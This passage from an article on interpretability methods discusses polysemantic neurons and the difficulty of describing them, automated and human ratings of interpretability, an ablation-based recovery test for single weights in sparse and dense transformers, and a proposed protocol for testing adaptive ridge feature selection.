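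Some researchers regard SAE features as a useful decomposition rather than the model's true units, and see less need for consistency. *Position* replies that a useful decomposition is still worth more if others can reproduce it, although results from a single run are fine for exploration. For adaptive ridge, the practical check is to repeat the selection on a second SAE and see whether the chosen latents have close matches.

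### Few items can still be hard to read

One selected neuron can be harder to understand than ten. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia 70M that distinguished "prime factors" almost perfectly from similar phrases in their test data. In a wider sample of text, it also activated on many unrelated fragments, including "International Coven". Looking only at its strongest activations would also be misleading, because 16 of the top 20 examples in a sample of ten billion words and word fragments were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

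Rare categories can go unnoticed in the same way. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare in the random comparison text to affect the score.

One way to measure readability is to show people examples and ask them to rate how clear the meaning is, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did when they compared gated and standard SAEs. Ratings are slow to collect, and a rater who sees only the strongest examples may give a high score to a neuron with many meanings.

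Automated methods can cover more candidates. Typically, one language model writes a description from examples, another uses it to predict activations on new text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. The new text needs to include weak activations, or the description may cover only one of several meanings. *Position* used a related method to compare latents from two SAEs. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the least similar. These ratings measure whether two descriptions agree, but both could be wrong.

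### Testing explanations by ablation

A description can also be tested against a component's effect on the output. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for single weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for where the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied:

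recovery = 1 − (increase in loss with the weight restored there)/(increase in loss without the weight).

They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover very little. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0008, the recovery there is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, above the 0.75 needed to pass. A rule that applies to more than half of the text fails automatically.

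The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only those that passed reliably across ten more text samples.

| Model | Original text | New text | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

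In the first model, from Gao and colleagues, one weight matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". The input weights of a neuron in the same model encode separate rules for numbers with one, two and three digits, although the neuron seems at first to detect numbers in general.

The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between 9.6% and 1.5% suggests that readability depends heavily on how the model was trained. If the candidates have no simple meaning, no selection method can make them readable. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass reliably, although some may follow rules about meaning or longer context that the method can't express.

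The order of the models is more informative than the exact rates, because using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but left the order the same. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that the rules do not explain what the weight computes.

### A test protocol for adaptive ridge

A good test of adaptive ridge would have a known correct answer but keep the correlations found in a real model. One way is to add a connection from a few chosen neurons to the score of a token that the model otherwise never produces. Within that layer, only the chosen neurons affect the score through the new connection, but their activations remain as correlated with those of other neurons as before.

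1. **Plant the features.** Choose ten neurons in one layer, five of which have a neighbour with a correlation of at least 0.8. Give them effects that range from well below the selection cutoff to well above it. The target for the regression is the score they add, plus random noise, since without noise the problem could be too easy.
2. **Compare methods at equal size.** Run adaptive ridge, MSA-lasso, the plain lasso and a simple ranking by correlation on the same candidates. Choose penalties that give each method 5, 10 and then 20 neurons.
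3. **Count the correct neurons twice.** The first count accepts only the planted neurons. The second also accepts a close neighbour in place of a planted neuron, with at most one hit for each.
4. **Resample.** Repeat the selection on 100 random halves of the documents, and run adaptive ridge from several starting weights. Record how often each neuron and each correlated group appears.
5. **Intervene.** On new documents, remove each selected set, keep only that set, and swap its members for their neighbours. Subtract the score in the unedited model, so that only the new connection counts. Do the same for 99 random sets of equal size. If a selected set were no better than a random one, it would beat all 99 only about once in 100 tries.
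6. **Repeat with a natural property.** Use a label such as "French" and measure the model's predictions on French text. The right neurons are unknown here, so the comparison rests on ablation. People who do not know which method chose a neuron should then describe it and use the description to predict its activity on new text.

Steps 1 to 4 would show whether adaptive ridge finds the right neurons when strong rivals are present, and step 5 would confirm that the planted neurons differ from their neighbours in effect. If adaptive ridge beats the lasso only when neighbours count as correct, it finds the right groups but not the right neurons within them. A researcher should then report the groups and use ablation to choose between the neurons in each.
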